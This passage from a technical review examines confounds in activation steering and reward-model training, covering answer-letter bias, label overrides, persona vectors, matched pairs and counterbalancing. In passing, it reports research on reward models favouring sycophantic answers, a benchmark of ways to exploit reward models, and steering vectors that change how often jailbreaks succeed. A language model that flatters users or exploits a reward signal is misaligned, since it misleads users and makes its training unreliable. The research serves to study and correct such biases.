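In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found that letters still mattered after balancing. They built CAA vectors for 40 datasets and two chat models, Llama-2-7b and Qwen-1.5-14b, with each letter marking the behaviour equally often. They also balanced "Yes" and "No" in the many datasets that used them as options. They then steered the models on each test question at seven strengths and measured how quickly the score of the behaviour's letter rose relative to the other letter's as the strength increased. They call this slope the question's steerability.

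Steerability varied widely within each dataset. In several datasets, the vector pushed the answers to almost half of the questions the wrong way. Steerability also depended on which letter marked the behaviour. Vectors for corrigibility worked better when that letter was B, while those for a dataset about self-awareness worked better when it was A. Vectors also generally tended to work better when the answer showing the behaviour was "Yes". These biases explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets, but in others most of it was unexplained.

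A letter bias can reverse a vector's effect on some questions. Suppose a vector has a slope of 0.5 towards the behaviour and a slope of 1 towards the letter B, whichever answer B labels. Steerability is then 1.5 on questions where B labels the answer showing the behaviour, and −0.5 on questions where A does. If the questions are split evenly, the average is 0.5, which looks like modest success even though half the questions move the wrong way.

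Balancing should have removed $\ell$ from the vector, so the bias must have another source. The behaviour's direction may overlap with a direction that makes the model favour one letter. Alternatively, the model may respond differently to the same vector depending on how the options are arranged. Tan and colleagues suspect that the vectors encode spurious factors, but their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

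### Changing the answer code after building the vector

A letter can also enter a vector before it appears in the text, because a model's activations just before it answers reflect the answer it is about to give. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* with NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviours as taboo, normal or expected depending on the context. In one of their pairs, cooking food on a boat is taboo for the engineer and expected for the chef.

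Every prompt ended with "Answer:", and the researchers recorded the activation there. When they built the vectors, the letter A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. A vector from taboo to expected therefore also points from "about to say A" to "about to say C".

To separate the two, they froze each vector and changed only what the letters meant in the test questions. If A now means expected, B taboo and C normal, a vector that captures the meaning should favour A over B, whereas one that captures the letters should still favour C over A. The table shows the average effects for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three contrasts between labels. Each effect is the change in the difference between two answers' log-probabilities, minus the effect of random vectors of the same length.

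| Meaning of A, B and C in the test | Effect on the original letters | Effect on the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (as in training) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The vectors kept most of their effect on the original letters but had little consistent effect on the intended meaning. The 2.18 in the fifth row probably arises because taboo kept the letter A, so steering away from A still counted as steering away from taboo.

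Gao and colleagues also reordered the options and replaced the labels A, B and C with X, Y and Z or 1, 2 and 3. The effect depended more on an option's label than on its position. It partly carried over to the corresponding new label, for example from C to Z, but was much weaker. In Mistral-7B it fell from 4.68 with the original letters to 0.97 with X, Y and Z and 0.32 with numbers.

Some letter effect was inevitable because each letter always had the same meaning in the data used to build the vectors. The size of the effect is the useful finding, and a test that paired letters with meanings in the same way would not have revealed it.

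### When the effect follows the meaning

The result depended on the model, the dataset and the layer. In the full set of NormBank tests, Qwen2.5-7B followed the meaning more than the original letters, while the other three models did the opposite. The same split appeared on MNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

On Social Chemistry 101, which labels actions as bad, OK or good, the average effect followed the meaning under all five new codes. However, Gao and colleagues steered three of the four models at about the middle layer in this test, and at a layer three-quarters of the way through in the main NormBank test. When they steered at the middle layer on NormBank, the average effect slightly favoured the meaning there too. The choice of layer may therefore explain much of the difference between the datasets.

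Extracting vectors from a point in the prompt before the answer options appeared cut their effect on the answer letter by 98%, from a probability change of 0.218 to 0.004. Their effect on the intended meaning was also tiny, at 0.007, so extracting earlier removed almost all of the confound but didn't produce a useful vector.

To find the letter effect in a vector, Gao and colleagues calculated which small changes to an activation would most increase the model's preference for one letter over another. They did this for many prompts and found the 4 to 16 directions that best summarised those changes. They then split each steering vector into the part along these directions and the rest.

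| Part of the vector | Share of squared norm | Share of letter effect kept |
|---|---|---|
| Along the letter-sensitive directions | 15.4% | 96.3% |
| The remainder | 84.6% | 1.0% |

The squared norm is the square of a vector's length, so the first part is about 39% as long as the whole vector. The effect is concentrated partly because of the method, since the researchers chose the directions that most affect letters and then measured an effect on letters. Random vectors of the same length along these directions had less than a twentieth of the effect, which is better evidence that the steering vectors had learned the letters. Removing the letter-sensitive part didn't reveal a strong effect on meaning either.

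Averaging vectors built under all six codes worked better. At the original length, this balanced vector raised scores under the original code by 1.26, compared with 4.62 for the unbalanced one, so nearly three-quarters of the unbalanced vector's apparent success had depended on the fixed code. When the models answered with the words "taboo", "normal" or "expected" instead of letters, the balanced vector had the larger effect (3.91 compared with 2.85). Even with the balanced vector, Mistral slightly favoured the original letters.

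Gao and colleagues also tested published CAA vectors for hallucination and refusal. With A and B swapped in the test questions, the average effect was 94–110% of its original size. This suggests the vectors don't simply favour one letter, but it doesn't rule out the bias Tan and colleagues found. If each letter marks the behaviour in half the test questions, swapping all the letters makes the easily steered questions hard to steer and the hard ones easy, so the average stays the same.

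### Output labels and apparent repairs

A steering vector can carry an output label, just as it can carry an answer letter. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026), a vector looked as if it had repaired a model's reasoning because it carried such a label.

They mainly tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model, by asking it whether a second statement followed from a first ("entailment") or conflicted with it ("contradiction"). The model correctly accepted that if Alice is a friend of Bob, Bob is a friend of Alice. But it also accepted that if Alice is married to Bob, Alice is married to Alice. It missed all 4,957 contradictions in the test.

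Adding a steering vector at layer 13 of 16 raised accuracy on contradictions to 100%. A vector that made the model say "contradiction" every time would do equally well. At first the researchers applied the vector only to rules whose correct answer was "contradiction", so the test couldn't reveal this. They therefore developed a check called cross-rule transfer:

1. Test the unsteered model on related rules and keep those on which it is at least 95% accurate. In this case, the correct answer to all of these was "entailment".
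2. Apply the vector to every question about those rules.
3. Measure how much accuracy falls, and count how many of the errors are the label that the vector was meant to encourage.
4. If accuracy stays at 95% or more, classify the vector as a general repair. If it falls and most errors are the encouraged label, classify the vector as a label override.

With steering, accuracy on 500 questions fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the number of "contradiction" answers rose from 2 to 298. The test needed the already-solved rules to require a different label, because if they had also required "contradiction", a vector that only overrode the label would have passed perfectly.

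### Which examples made the vector?

The formula for this vector subtracts the average activation of failures from that of successes. The vector's meaning therefore depends on which examples are in each group, and the paper describes the groups inconsistently.

According to the paper's appendix, the successes and the failures each contained 100 contradiction questions. The model answered "contradiction" in the successes and "entailment" in the failures, so successes minus failures points towards "contradiction", which agrees with what the vector did. But the main text gives the direction as entailment minus contradiction, which has the opposite sign. Elsewhere it describes the successes as mostly entailment questions and the failures as mostly contradiction questions. The model would then have answered "entailment" in both groups, so their difference would reflect the type of question rather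 than the model's answer.

If the appendix is right, the groups contain a second confound. The successes came from "few-shot" prompts, which include worked examples, while the failures came from the model's ordinary performance. The vector could therefore also encode whether the prompt contains examples.

Other tests support the label explanation. Steering only while the model wrote its final label restored all the missed contradictions, but steering only during the preceding reasoning restored none. Yuan and Vlachos also replaced the vector with a constant added directly to the scores of the label words. On three other reasoning tasks, this gave exactly the same accuracy as the vector. On one of them, the model switched from always answering "entailment" to always answering "contradiction", and its accuracy was 50% in both cases.

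Yuan and Vlachos write that no steering strength restores accuracy on contradictions without harming accuracy on entailments, but their table reports 100% accuracy at strengths from 0.25 to 1.0, below the 1.5 they used in the main test. Unsteered accuracy in the table is 69.6%, which suggests that the table covers both kinds of question. If so, a weaker vector fixed the contradictions without causing new errors.

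Even passing the cross-rule transfer check would not prove that the vector had repaired the reasoning. Suppose the model scores "entailment" above "contradiction" by 4 points on true entailments and by 1 point on contradictions. Adding 2 points to "contradiction" in every case would make all the answers correct, while adding 5 would make every answer "contradiction". A label override can therefore pass the check if it is weak enough, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure.

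The main result also comes from a single model with 1 billion parameters. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model was only 45.2% accurate on the entailment rules before steering, so it didn't qualify for the test. A DeepSeek model gave almost no answers in the required format without steering, but steering raised its accuracy on one balanced task from 0% to 100%. Yuan and Vlachos attribute this to the vector forcing a label in the right format. But the steered model used both labels, and a fixed label could get only half the answers right on a balanced task. The vector may have helped the model express answers it could already work out.

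### Topic

Free-text examples avoid answer letters and fixed labels, but they can differ in topic. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately created this problem for ten concepts from AxBench. They sorted the instructions into five topics and built two datasets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and about 90% of the examples in the other came from a single topic.

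The first method tested, grand-mean centering, subtracts the average of all the concepts' averages from the target concept's average. Steered answers were scored from 0 to 2 on a combination of concept expression, relevance to the instruction and fluency. With the skewed data, the method's score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Its vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the direction of the overused topic, so it mostly encoded that topic.

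The paper's own method, contrastive covariance steering, scored 0.543 on the skewed data, or 88% of its score on the natural mix. Its cosine similarity with the topic direction was only 0.071. A version of grand-mean centering that used topic labels to remove the topic direction scored 0.583, so the new method came close without using them.

### How the covariance projection works

The method keeps directions along which the target concept's examples stand out and discards directions along which other concepts' examples also vary. Let $\mu_G$ be the average of all the concepts' averages. For each concept $c$, the following matrix describes how far its activations $h$ lie from $\mu_G$ in every direction:

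$$S_c = \text{average of }(h-\mu_G)(h-\mu_G)^\top$$

For a target concept $t$, the method subtracts the average matrix of the other concepts:

$$A_t = S_t - r\,\bar S_{\text{other}}$$

The number $r$ controls how strongly the method penalises variation in the other concepts. The method then finds the $k$ eigenvectors of $A_t$ with the largest eigenvalues and projects the grand-mean vector $\mu_t-\mu_G$ onto their span, which removes the part of the vector outside it.

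For example, suppose activations have one dimension for the concept and one for topic. The target's examples come mostly from one topic, so its grand-mean vector is (1, 2), with twice as much topic as concept. The other concepts' examples cover many topics but rarely express the target concept. Let the matrices be:

$$S_t=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&4.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad \bar S_{\text{other}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0\\0&6\end{pmatrix}$$

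The original vector had 2 units of topic for each unit of concept. With $k=1$, projection reduces this to 0.47 if $r=1$ and 0.13 if $r=3$.

This works because topic also varies in the other concepts' data. If only the target's examples used bullet points, the other data would provide no evidence that bullet points were irrelevant, so the projection would tend to keep them as part of the concept. The projection can also remove part of the intended concept if related concepts vary along the same direction.

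The projection also helped with ordinary data, raising the AxBench scores of plain difference-of-means vectors by 0.28 to 0.36 across three models. Some of that gain may come from choosing $k$ and $r$ separately for each concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt still scored higher on AxBench than any steering method.

### Personas in different kinds of text

Xenos and colleagues could identify the topic as a confound because they had planted it. The kind of text used to show a behaviour is harder to separate from the behaviour. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, examined this with persona vectors, which are differences of means for character traits. They built vectors for "evil" from three kinds of text written by OLMo-3-7B, a model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions:

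- **Description:** the prompt describes the character of someone called Alex, then asks what he would do in a situation, such as finding a neighbour's wallet.
- **Dialogue:** the model writes Alex's next line in a conversation.
- **Narration:** the model continues a story, after reading example stories that establish the character.

The other side of each contrast showed a harmless character. The researchers tested every vector on all three kinds of text, and a judge model rated how evil the output was from 0 to 100. Unsteered text scored between 1 and 2. The table shows how much each vector raised the score.

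| Vector built from | Tested on description | Tested on dialogue | Tested on narration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | +11.2 | +21.5 | +6.7 |
| Dialogue | +8.8 | +18.8 | +3.7 |
| Narration | +7.7 | +25.5 | +5.8 |
| All three combined | +9.0 | +20.1 | +8.3 |

All the increases were statistically significant except the +3.7. Vectors from a single kind of text worked as well on the other two kinds as on their own, with average increases of 12.3 and 11.9 respectively. So the vectors must share something that isn't specific to a format.

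However, the vectors pointed in different directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.5 between any two. They also produced different kinds of evil. Description vectors led to more attacks by characters whose pride had been hurt, while dialogue vectors led to more harm in the name of a moral cause and very little cruelty for pleasure. Some of the difference in direction may be noise, because only 14% of the dialogue texts passed the quality filter, compared with 72% of the descriptions.

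In a second model, Apertus-8B, the kind of text mattered more. The average score was 21.9 when the vector and the test used the same kind of text, and 13.6 when they didn't. For the OLMo model, the original judge gave description vectors the highest average score, but a second judge scored dialogue vectors highest. Description vectors produced the least coherent text on average, at 56 out of 100, compared with 71 for dialogue and 72 for narration.

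### Reading a vector's contents

These tests infer a vector's contents from its effects. A sparse autoencoder could reveal them more directly by breaking the vector into parts. It is a network that expresses an activation as a sum of a few features, many of which people can interpret. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) shows why the obvious way of doing this is misleading.

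When an autoencoder was used to decompose a CAA vector for corrigibility in Gemma 2 2B, four of the vector's five strongest features were also among the five strongest for a vector of zeros. The autoencoder adds constants that suit normal activations, and a steering vector is so much shorter than those activations that the constants dominate the result. Lengthening the vector doesn't fix this, because the subtraction that produced it removed components that all normal activations share.

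The autoencoder can also represent only positive amounts of each feature. About half of the features active in the corrigibility pairs were stronger in the negative examples, so the steering vector should contain negative amounts of them. The autoencoder leaves these features out and may show unrelated ones in their place.

Mayne and colleagues propose breaking down the activations from each side of the contrastive pairs separately, then subtracting one result from the other. They had not yet tested whether a vector rebuilt this way steers as well as the original.

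### When an impure vector is good enough

A developer may reasonably reply that a steering vector only has to work. The persona vectors point in quite different directions, and all make the model more evil. Tan and colleagues also found that vectors often still worked with extra instructions in the prompt, such as a request to show less of the behaviour. Across their datasets, steerability with and without the extra instructions had a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. A politeness vector that also makes replies a little longer may be acceptable in a customer service chatbot.

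This defence depends on a reliable test of whether the vector works, and multiple-choice tests can be poor evidence of that. Gao and colleagues applied three published CAA vectors to Llama 2 chat models and had judge models rate the free-text answers from 0 to 10.

| Vector | Effect on multiple-choice answers | Change in free-text rating |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Clear increase | +1.60 |
| Refusal | Clear increase | −0.13 (not significant) |
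| Sycophancy | No increase | +1.11 |

A developer who relied on multiple-choice results would have kept a refusal vector that didn't make the models refuse more often and rejected a sycophancy vector that worked. Even the hallucination result came almost entirely from the larger of the two models.

A vector's purity matters more when a researcher uses steering to explain how a model works. If the vector changes the final label, the researcher can't tell from this whether the model's reasoning was faulty or has improved. Purity also matters when the confound could have a different effect in use, as it would if a developer built a vector with one answer code and then applied it to questions with another.

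Side effects can also build up over a conversation. Xenos and colleagues found that over 20 turns, the share of fluent replies fell from 65% to 13% with plain CAA vectors, which often made the model repeat itself. With the covariance projection, it fell from 98% to 83%. Confounds may not be the only cause, since steering too strongly can also damage fluency and the steering strength was set separately for each method.

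The most serious side effects concern safety. Li, Fastowski and colleagues found in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* that CAA vectors consistently changed how often jailbreaks succeeded. A developer who adds a vector to change a model's tone therefore needs to repeat the safety tests with the vector switched on.

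## Do matched pairs and counterbalancing remove confounds?

A developer can deal with a confound before training by changing the examples. Matching makes the two sides of each pair alike in some property, such as length. Counterbalancing lets them differ, but in each direction equally often. Both can work well on a confound the developer knows about and can measure, but neither reliably removes confounds that nobody has noticed. Their effects also differ between probes, steering vectors and preference training.

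### Ways to build controlled pairs

The simplest control is a minimal edit, which changes only the words that express the concept. The templates in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* vary only the last word. For images, the researchers used an editing model to change the same picture in two opposite ways, for example making a person happier in one version and sadder in the other. They inspected every pair and redid the failed edits, which were fewer than 5%. Inspecting every pair is practical with 100 pairs per concept, but not with hundreds of thousands.

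Changing one word is rarely enough to make a whole response vaguer or more flattering. A developer can instead ask a language model to rewrite the response so that only that quality changes, but the rewrite may differ in other ways too.

To match on bins, the developer sorts existing responses into bins by length, then pairs responses from the same bin or draws equal numbers for the two sides from each bin. Wide bins leave some of the length difference in place.

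To counterbalance a confound, a developer swaps which side has it in half the examples, as researchers do with answer letters in steering data. Singhal and colleagues counterbalanced length by keeping, for each range of length differences, as many pairs with a longer chosen response as with a shorter one. Their reward model still favoured longer responses on dialogue data, but less so on technical questions.

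A crossed design includes every combination of concept and confound, like the four kinds of prompt that separated testing from benchmark format.

### Repairing a formality pair

Venkatesh and Kurapath built a formality vector from 50 pairs of prompts. In one pair, the formal prompt is "Draft a professional email summarizing quarterly performance" and the informal one is "Text a friend about how the quarter went." These prompts also differ in medium, recipient and task. Neither is especially formal itself, since both are requests for a kind of writing. The table shows one way to fix the pair in four steps.

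| Repair | Formal side | Informal side | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the same medium, recipient and task | Write a formal email to a colleague about the quarter's results. | Write a casual email to a colleague about the quarter's results. | Medium, recipient, task and length | The words "formal" and "casual" |
| 2. Replace the requests with formal and informal text | Revenue increased by 4% this quarter. I would appreciate your thoughts. | Revenue went up 4% this quarter. Let me know your thoughts. | Naming the style | Only the informal side contains a command |
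| 3. Put the command on the formal side in half the pairs | Revenue increased by 4% this quarter. Kindly send me your thoughts. | Revenue went up 4% this quarter. I'd really like your thoughts. | Commands, on average | Every pair is a business email |
| 4. Add other topics, media and recipients | You are cordially invited to dinner on Friday. | You should totally come to dinner on Friday. | Dependence on business emails | A formal message to a friend is unusual |

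The first two repairs are matching, and the third is counterbalancing. In the second, both sides have 11 words and end with the same word, so a researcher who uses the last word's activation compares the same word in the same position. The fourth makes the vector less specific to one setting, but it can also make the formal side the stranger one. Adding settings where casual writing would be odd, such as a letter to a court, can offset this.

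To check whether the repairs worked, a developer has to measure the confounds as well as the formality of the steered text, for example by counting how often the output is an email. Venkatesh and Kurapath found that vectors pointing in quite different directions often had similar effects on the trait they measured, so the repaired and original vectors could score the same on formality even if only the original made the model write emails.

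### Rewriting twice

A language model that rewrites a response tends to make changes it wasn't asked to make. In *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever it had been asked to change. Comparing an original response with its rewrite therefore also measures the effect of the typos.

Reber and colleagues' solution is to rewrite the response a second time, back to its original state, and compare the two rewrites. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for positive sentiment and subtracts 2 for typos:

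| Version | Sentiment | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Positive | Yes | 4 |
| First rewrite | Negative | No | 5 |
| Second rewrite | Positive | No | 6 |

The original scores 1 point less than the first rewrite, so positive sentiment seems to lower the score. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of +1.

More generally, let $f(1)$ and $f(0)$ be the parts of the score that come from having and lacking the attribute, and let $g$ be the part that comes from everything the rewriter might alter by accident. The two comparisons are:

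$$\text{one rewrite:}\quad f(1)-f(0)+g(\xi)-g(\xi')$$

$$\text{two rewrites:}\quad f(1)-f(0)+g(\xi'')-g(\xi')$$

Here $\xi$ describes the accidental features of the original, $\xi'$ those of the first rewrite and $\xi''$ those of the second. If the rewriter makes the same kinds of accidental change in both directions, the last two terms in the second line cancel on average.

The proof therefore assumes that accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that the reward is a sum with no interaction between those changes and the attribute. The first assumption can easily fail. A model may add facts when asked to lengthen an answer and remove them when asked to shorten it. The longer version then contains more facts however many times the model rewrites it.

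Reber and colleagues check for accidental changes by comparing the second rewrite's rewards with the original's. These differed on a set of dialogues rewritten for sentiment, so comparing originals with single rewrites would have been misleading. But the check can miss changes that depend on the direction of the rewrite. For example, if the first rewrite adds facts and the second removes them, the rewards return to their original values.

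### Five biases in preference models

The main test of matched pairs in preference models is *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025). It covers five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote the answers to increase the feature, and rewrote them again to reduce it. The two rewrites formed the test pairs.

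Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Paid annotators judged four of the features, and the researchers judged vagueness themselves because many of the vagueness questions needed expert knowledge. They compared the human choices with those of four reward models and three general-purpose models acting as judges.

They report skew, the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration, the share in which its choice differs from the human majority's. A model can match people on skew and still have high miscalibration. For example, if the model and the human majority each choose the flattering answer in half the pairs, but independently of each other, they disagree on about half the pairs.

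The reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. They chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. They chose the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, but people also liked structure, so miscalibration was only about 15%. The general-purpose models chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half. Miscalibration averaged 39.4% across all the features.

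The reward models' training data partly explain this. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. The imbalance for jargon is small compared with the gap between the models and people, so Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the models exaggerate weak patterns in the data.

However, the pairs are not perfectly matched. In the paper's example of a length edit, the longer version adds that exercise should last at least 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol, so it also contains more information and more jargon. In the example for vagueness, the vague answer is a series of labelled points, while the specific one is ordinary prose. The models strongly prefer structure, so their apparent preference for vagueness may be partly a preference for labelled points.

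The paper gives the same instruction for removing structure as for removing sycophancy. This may be a copying error, but if the researchers used that instruction to make the structure pairs, the structure results are unreliable.

Double rewriting also protects skew less well than it protects an average reward. Reber and colleagues' proof covers the average difference in reward, but skew is the share of pairs in which that difference is positive. Accidental changes that cancel in the average can still reverse individual comparisons, which tends to pull skew towards 50%.

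### Training on counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the reward models with counterfactual data augmentation, which adds examples showing what a response would look like if one feature changed. They selected training pairs in which neither response had a given feature, then had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to add it and left the chosen response unchanged. They fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, sometimes with a few hundred ordinary ones.

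Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between model and human skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The table shows the change for each feature in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
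| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The models' agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. The models chose the longer version less often, but it is uncertain whether their choices became more like people's.

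In the new pairs, only the rejected response has the feature, and it was already the worse response, so the pairs are neither matched nor counterbalanced. The feature becomes a confound in the opposite direction, and a reward model can learn to penalize lists in general. The extra training works when the model starts out favoring the feature too much, as with jargon. But before that training, the reward models favored structure about as much as people did and sycophancy slightly less. Training them against both features may have made their choices worse, although the intervals are too wide to be sure.

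GPT-4o had also rewritten only the rejected side, so the models could learn to penalise traces of its rewriting. That penalty would mostly cancel out in the test, where GPT-4o had rewritten both sides. But GPT-4o followed similar instructions when rewriting text for training and for the test, so the results don't show whether the models would also stop favouring jargon written by people or by other models.

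### Swapping responses between prompts

A developer can also balance features without listing them. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) paired each prompt with its own responses and with the responses to two other prompts. They labelled a response written for the prompt as better than one written for another prompt, and two responses written for other prompts as a tie. Singhal and colleagues had earlier tried a simpler version without ties and found that it reduced the correlation with length.

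In the added pairs that have a winner, each response wins the four times it appears with its own prompt and loses the four times it appears with a different one. Its length, formatting and recurring phrases therefore appear in winning responses as often as in losing ones, whether or not anyone has measured them.

This weakens confounds but does not remove them completely, because the original pairs are still in the data. Suppose every chosen response has bold text and no rejected one does. For each prompt, five pairs with a winner then differ in bold text:

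| Comparison | Number of pairs | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen against rejected (the original pair) | 1 | Bold |
| Chosen against a rejected response to another prompt | 2 | Bold |
| Rejected against a chosen response to another prompt | 2 | Not bold |

Bold text wins in three of the five, or 60%, compared with 100% in the original data. A reward model could also learn to prefer relevant responses, and to prefer bold text when both responses are relevant. Liu and colleagues claim to prove that training on the augmented data leaves no causal link between such artefacts and the preference, but they overlook this possibility.

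The researchers kept only the added pairs that their first reward model had got noticeably wrong, which should weaken the confounds further. The new reward model scored 84.2% on RewardBench, up from 80.6% for the first. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on difficult chat questions but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning.

They also used both reward models to label data for DPO. Training with the new labels raised the length-controlled win rate from 33.5% to 52.5%, while answers became 29% shorter. The raw win rate rose by only about 2 points. Leaving out the ties barely changed these results.

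In another test, Liu and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen responses. The reward model trained with swapped responses was less likely to select answers with this opening. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), from a separate team, also found swapping effective.

Swapping can't remove a confound that depends on the prompt. If annotators favour bold text in answers about maths but not in answers about code, this still looks like a genuine preference after swapping.

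### Separate pairs for length and content

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) varied length and content one at a time. They divided responses into five length bands and had GPT-4o mini write variants that either kept the meaning and changed the length, or changed the content and stayed in the same band. They produced about 945,000 new comparisons from 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response was longer.

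Changing only the length reversed a reference reward model's preference in 47% of the original pairs. Kim and colleagues collected the variants that caused these reversals, added the matching variants with different content, and trained reward models on the combined data.

Kim and colleagues tested the models on cases where people preferred a much shorter response. A standard reward model matched the human choice in 24.9% of these cases before the extra training and 49.3% after. They present this as a large gain, but random guessing would score 50%. The trained model's average accuracy on RewardBench was also close to chance, at 50.6%, and its accuracy on ordinary chat questions fell from 71.8% to 49.1%. The training seems to have removed the preference for longer responses without teaching the model to recognise better content.

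The language model trained with this reward model nevertheless had a length-controlled win rate of 37.2%, compared with 19.0% for the model trained with the original reward model. Its answers were also 45% shorter. It is unclear why a reward model that scored near chance would have this effect. Another method, ODIN, produced a reward model with similar scores, but the language model trained with it had a win rate of only 12.2%.

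### Where controlled pairs fall short

Controlled edits may cover too few ways of expressing a concept. Kaushik and colleagues used counterfactual edits in earlier work on text classification. According to Bharadwaj and colleagues, Joshi and He (2022) found that generic edits can be ineffective when they lack diversity. For example, if every informal sentence is made by adding contractions, a probe can learn to detect contractions and miss slang, even though each pair is well matched. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) notes that methods such as Crome, which trains reward models on counterfactual pairs, typically lack theoretical guarantees.

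Matching also controls only for features that someone has measured. *HARVE* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,203 matched pairs covering 13 ways of exploiting a reward model. Its analyses suggest that several directions in a model's activations describe this exploitation better than isolated surface cues do. If so, a developer could match pairs on every such cue and still leave some exploitable differences in the data.

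Controlling one feature can make a model rely more on another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with and without a length penalty. The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, but the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, training changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

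The same could happen when a developer removes a length bias by changing the data, for example with matched pairs, instead of adding a length penalty. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring other features, such as confidence and sycophancy, in what the trained model writes. They reviewed 30 published methods and found none with enough of this evidence to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere. For example, Bharadwaj and colleagues tested their corrected reward models on fixed pairs but did not use those reward models to train a language model.

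Some concepts can't be separated from surface form. None of the repairs to the formality pair removed the difference between "increased" and "went up," because word choice is part of what makes writing formal. Matching the vocabulary would narrow the concept, perhaps to only sentence structure and punctuation.

Applying a formality vector to image generation can test whether it contains more than vocabulary. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* found that a vector built from formal and colloquial language made generated images show more formal clothing and design, so that vector must have contained more than word choice. It could represent a general idea of formality, or only the offices and suits that often go with formal writing.

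Matching can also introduce a new difference. A detailed answer is usually longer than a brief one, so making them equal in length means cutting the detailed answer or padding the brief one. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' vagueness pairs, GPT-4o had to make the specific answer about as long as the vague one by going deeper into a single point. The specific answer therefore covers fewer points, and a reader who wanted an overview might reasonably dislike that.

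### Choosing between matching and counterbalancing

Suppose a developer has matched length exactly within every pair, or has balanced it so that the length differences average to zero. The effect depends on the method:

| Method or goal | Length matched within pairs | Length balanced across pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Removes length | Removes length, on average |
| PCA on paired differences | Removes length | Length can dominate |
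| DPO | Gives no direct signal about length | Can teach a length bias if length still goes with the size of the quality gap |
| Probe that maximises the margin | Can still use length | Can still use length |
| Correcting a model that already favours length | Little help | Can help, if quality gaps don't depend on length |

The four replies that misled a max-margin probe earlier form two pairs, one long and one short, each perfectly matched on length. The probe treats the replies as four separate examples, so it can still use length to separate the two mild ones. To prevent this, a developer also has to make sure that the long and short replies are equally polite or curt.

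The last row matters for reward models that already have a bias. When both responses have the same length, a model that favours longer responses makes no extra mistakes, so training has no errors from the bias to correct. Including some pairs in which the better response is much shorter exposes the bias.

The two controls also rest on different assumptions. Matching assumes that both sides of a pair can share a property without losing the concept, and that the pairs that can be matched are typical of the rest. Counterbalancing assumes that the differences offset each other. If the polite reply is 100 words longer in half the pairs and 10 words shorter in the other half, each side is longer equally often, but polite replies are still 45 words longer on average.

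Counterbalancing also requires many more examples as confounds are added. With $k$ confounds that each have two values, a fully crossed design has $2^k$ combinations, and each one needs examples of both sides. The five features in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* would give 32 combinations. Ten features would give 1,024, which would require 51,200 pairs at 50 pairs per combination.

It is cheaper to balance each confound separately, but this can leave a combination that predicts the label perfectly:

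| | Email | Text message |
|---|---|---|
| Long | Formal | Informal |
| Short | Informal | Formal |

In both the formal and the informal examples, half are long and half are emails. Neither property alone predicts formality, but together they always do. A network trained with DPO could learn this rule, and so could a linear probe if the activations represent the combination.

Statisticians often reduce the number of conditions with a fractional factorial design, which uses only some of the combinations. A full design for a concept and six confounds needs 128 conditions, but eight are enough to balance them so that no single confound predicts the concept. With only eight, however, some pairs of confounds together do predict it, as in the table.

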